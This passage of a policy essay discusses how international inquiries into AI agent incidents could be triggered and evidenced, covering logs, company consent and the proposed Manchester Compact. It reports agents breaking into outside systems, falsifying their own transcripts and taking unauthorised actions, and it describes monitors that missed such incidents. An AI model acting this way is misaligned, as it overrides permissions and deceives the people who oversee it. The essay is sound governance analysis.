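**A stopping vote.** Under a treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention, C could demand inspections of the company and the data centre, and neither A nor B could vote to stop them. This rule would help C most, but national law can weaken it. The US law that implements the chemical treaty requires a warrant if a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection, and it lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. State A could join an AI treaty and put the same limits in its own law.

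**An automatic trigger** would start a desk review if the failure of several hospitals met a condition set in advance. C would not have to accuse anyone, and nobody could block the review from starting. The reviewers would have C's data and whatever was public, and they could report that A, B or the company had withheld the rest.

| Rule | Who could block the inquiry | Who could withhold the main evidence |
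|---|---|---|
| Request | The official who decides | A, B and the company |
| Approval vote | One permanent member, or seven members who do not vote in favour | Nobody lawfully, if the order is binding |
| Invitation | Nobody in C; A or B on its own territory | A, B and the company |
| Stopping vote | 31 council members | The company in court; A or B under national exceptions |
| Automatic trigger | Nobody | A, B and the company |

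The case would be harder if the company had published its model for anyone to download, because the customer could run a copy in B without the company's knowledge. The company would have no logs of the attack, and A would have little to hand over. C would have to depend on B and on the firm that rented out the computers for evidence. If the customer had run copies in ten countries, C would need all ten to cooperate.

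### Logs in place of samples

The main evidence about an agent is its *log*, the record of its actions and often of its written reasoning. Logs can last much longer than swabs, and Anthropic found the January incident in August by reading old transcripts. But a company can delete a log in seconds, and many routinely do, to save money or protect customers' privacy. An early order to preserve evidence therefore matters at least as much as in an outbreak, and the company can comply without letting investigators in.

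A copied log is as good as the original, so investigators may not need to travel, but they do need to know that nobody has altered it. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, can show that the log has not changed since someone copied it, but not that it was accurate to begin with. In more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR and Redwood studied, agents had falsified part of their own record. The cases the researchers saw were small and easy to notice, and they found no successful later changes to the original transcripts.

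The volume of logs is another problem. The agents in the Hugging Face case exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing provided by OpenAI, largely to run other AI agents that helped them read the material. METR says those agents were often unreliable. *How good are slop-vestigators?* tested AI models as investigators on the German wiki data and found that the best covered at most 51% of the findings on its checklist. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside a company, even when the testers altered the data to point to Anthropic. An international team could easily end up relying on tools made by the company it was investigating.

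Investigators of AI incidents have a large advantage over epidemiologists because they can rerun an incident. Anthropic restarted its models from points in the middle of the incidents and changed what they saw. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not change its behaviour much, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack by itself once it realised the systems were real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

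The logs alone would not have revealed either result, so investigators also need access to the exact version of the model that was running. METR and Redwood did not get this access for the model that accounted for most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it also denied investigators their best source of evidence.

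### The company as a second host

The chemical treaty's inspectors also visit private companies, but they deal mainly with governments. After an AI incident, the company's consent may matter more than the state's. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted METR without any government's involvement, and far faster than states usually admit investigators. OpenAI gave outsiders access eight days after it announced the incident, while the Secretary-General's team waited five months to enter Syria.

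This speed depends on goodwill, which is most likely to be lacking when the findings could be used against a company in a lawsuit. A government can compel its own companies to cooperate where the law allows, but it may not want to. State A could see its leading AI developer as a national asset and help it resist foreign investigators.

Trade secrets give a company a legitimate reason to withhold material. OpenAI let METR and Redwood publish only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others. Their private report to OpenAI had more than a hundred. OpenAI also removed some figures from the published version. Chemical inspectors protect secrets by negotiating what they see, and a similar approach could work here. Investigators might read all the material while on the company's premises, then publish only what is relevant to the incident. Someone outside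 the company would have to settle disputes about relevance.

### Three possible triggers

Some AI incidents should be easier to detect automatically than outbreaks because machines already record them. The following triggers are hypothetical. Each would start a desk review and require the companies involved to preserve their logs.

1. *Hospital trigger*: a computer failure makes at least three hospitals in one country divert ambulances for 24 hours.
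2. *Access trigger*: a developer or data-centre company confirms that a model entered or altered the systems of a foreign organisation without permission.
3. *Silence trigger*: someone outside the company publishes evidence that its model did this, and the company had not already reported it to a regulator.

| Case | Hospital trigger | Access trigger | Silence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware at the US hospital group Ascension, 2024 | Yes, a false alarm | No | No |
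| German wiki | No | Doubtful | Depends on when OpenAI reported |
| Hugging Face | No | Only if it affected a foreign organisation | Probably not |
| Four Claude incidents | No | Only if a victim was foreign | No |
| Invented case of states A, B and C | Yes | Only if a company checks and admits it | Only if an outsider traces it |

Most alarms from the hospital trigger would be false, as with outbreaks, because the cause it is meant to catch is rare and criminals regularly attack hospitals for ransom. Requiring that the attack involve AI would not help much, because criminals use AI too. After a recent attack on Britain's welfare department, the prime minister thought its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were still under way. A reviewer would need the logs to tell whether a person had used AI as a tool or an agent had acted by itself.

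The hospital trigger is hard to evade because a country can count diverted ambulances without the developer's help. But it would not cover an AI agent that stole every patient's record without disrupting the hospitals.

**The access trigger** is closer to the events that matter, but it depends on companies to look for them. In Anthropic's later, wider search, a first scan of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. The four incidents comprised seven runs, so the first scan flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for each run involved in an incident. Signs of internet access are therefore too common to serve as a trigger, and someone at the company has to confirm what happened.

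A careless or dishonest company could evade the trigger by not searching, by keeping few logs, or by describing a break-in as part of an exercise. Even an honest search can fail. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and one type of monitor it tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. A rule could count missing logs as meeting the condition, so that a company would gain nothing by deleting them. The meaning of "permission" is also open to dispute. DseWiki invited its users to edit, so OpenAI could argue that the agents had abused the site but had not broken into it.

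The silence trigger gives companies a reason to report early, whereas an automatic inquiry into outbreaks might discourage governments from doing so. Anthropic would not have set off the silence trigger, because it published its own incidents. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stayed quiet about that incident for weeks. Whether this would have set off the trigger depends on when the Commission received the report, which it would not disclose. The rule would therefore work only if regulators published the date they received each report.

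The weakness of relying on logs is that a rival company or a hostile government could forge them. The evidence should therefore come from a record that neither the accuser nor the developer controls, such as a website's edit history. This requirement would exclude break-ins on private systems, where the victim holds the only independent record and may prefer to keep the matter quiet.

The three would work better together than alone, and would produce a manageable number of reviews if the hospital trigger were strict. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Many of these presumably did not reach a foreign organisation.

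### Proposals for international inquiries

The most directly relevant proposal comes from METR, which urged companies after the Hugging Face break-in to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, to find out what drove the model's behaviour and how training had produced it. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. This would improve the evidence, but a company could decline to take part. The LessWrong commenter who objected to OpenAI's terms wanted a law that would make companies submit to an inquiry once an incident passed a "predetermined severity", and would give investigators the kind of access that American air accident investigators have. That trigger would be automatic, but nobody has drafted it.

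Other proposals deal with treaties. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He starts with the training of very large models, which inspectors could find by looking for big data centres. Such inspections would help less after an incident, because the copy of the model that caused harm may be running on a few rented computers, and investigators cannot count copies the way they count kilograms of uranium.

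Wilkinson (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, expects that governments may agree to much more after a crisis than before one. The paper recommends that they prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty texts and agree in advance which risks are unacceptable. Rules on access would suit such a text, since governments might accept a duty to open records just after seeing what happens without one. COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent, since governments did not give WHO a right of entry even after that crisis.

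A further proposal, for a global compact on extreme AI risks, was due to appear in Geneva in July 2026. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* supports it by citing similar rules in many countries and a planned American and Chinese protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists. Such a protocol is easier to agree on than inquiries, because it would let each government guard against outsiders without exposing its own companies.

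### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and "quick to report incidents". Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

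The announcement does not mention a power to open an inquiry. Independent checks are the closest measure, but they would examine how a company manages risk rather than investigate an incident, such as a model disabling a hospital. The announcement also does not specify who could send the experts or whether a company could refuse them. For now, Burnham is asking AI companies to be transparent and offering them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluations, so a company would still have to agree to that help.

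The institute would be an awkward choice to investigate some incidents. It was running the August test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, and a foreign victim of that test would want somebody else to investigate. The same would be true of any national institute that tests powerful models.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use the G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable as obstacles. The United States and China would host most of the inquiries, so a compact without them would mainly bind states with less to disclose. Most countries are also outside the G20, and state C could easily be one of them.

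Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But an international promise to admit experts is of little use if a country's law lets no one compel a company to open its records. A separate British bill on cyber security would at least require essential services, including health, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which would give investigators information from the victim but not from the developer.
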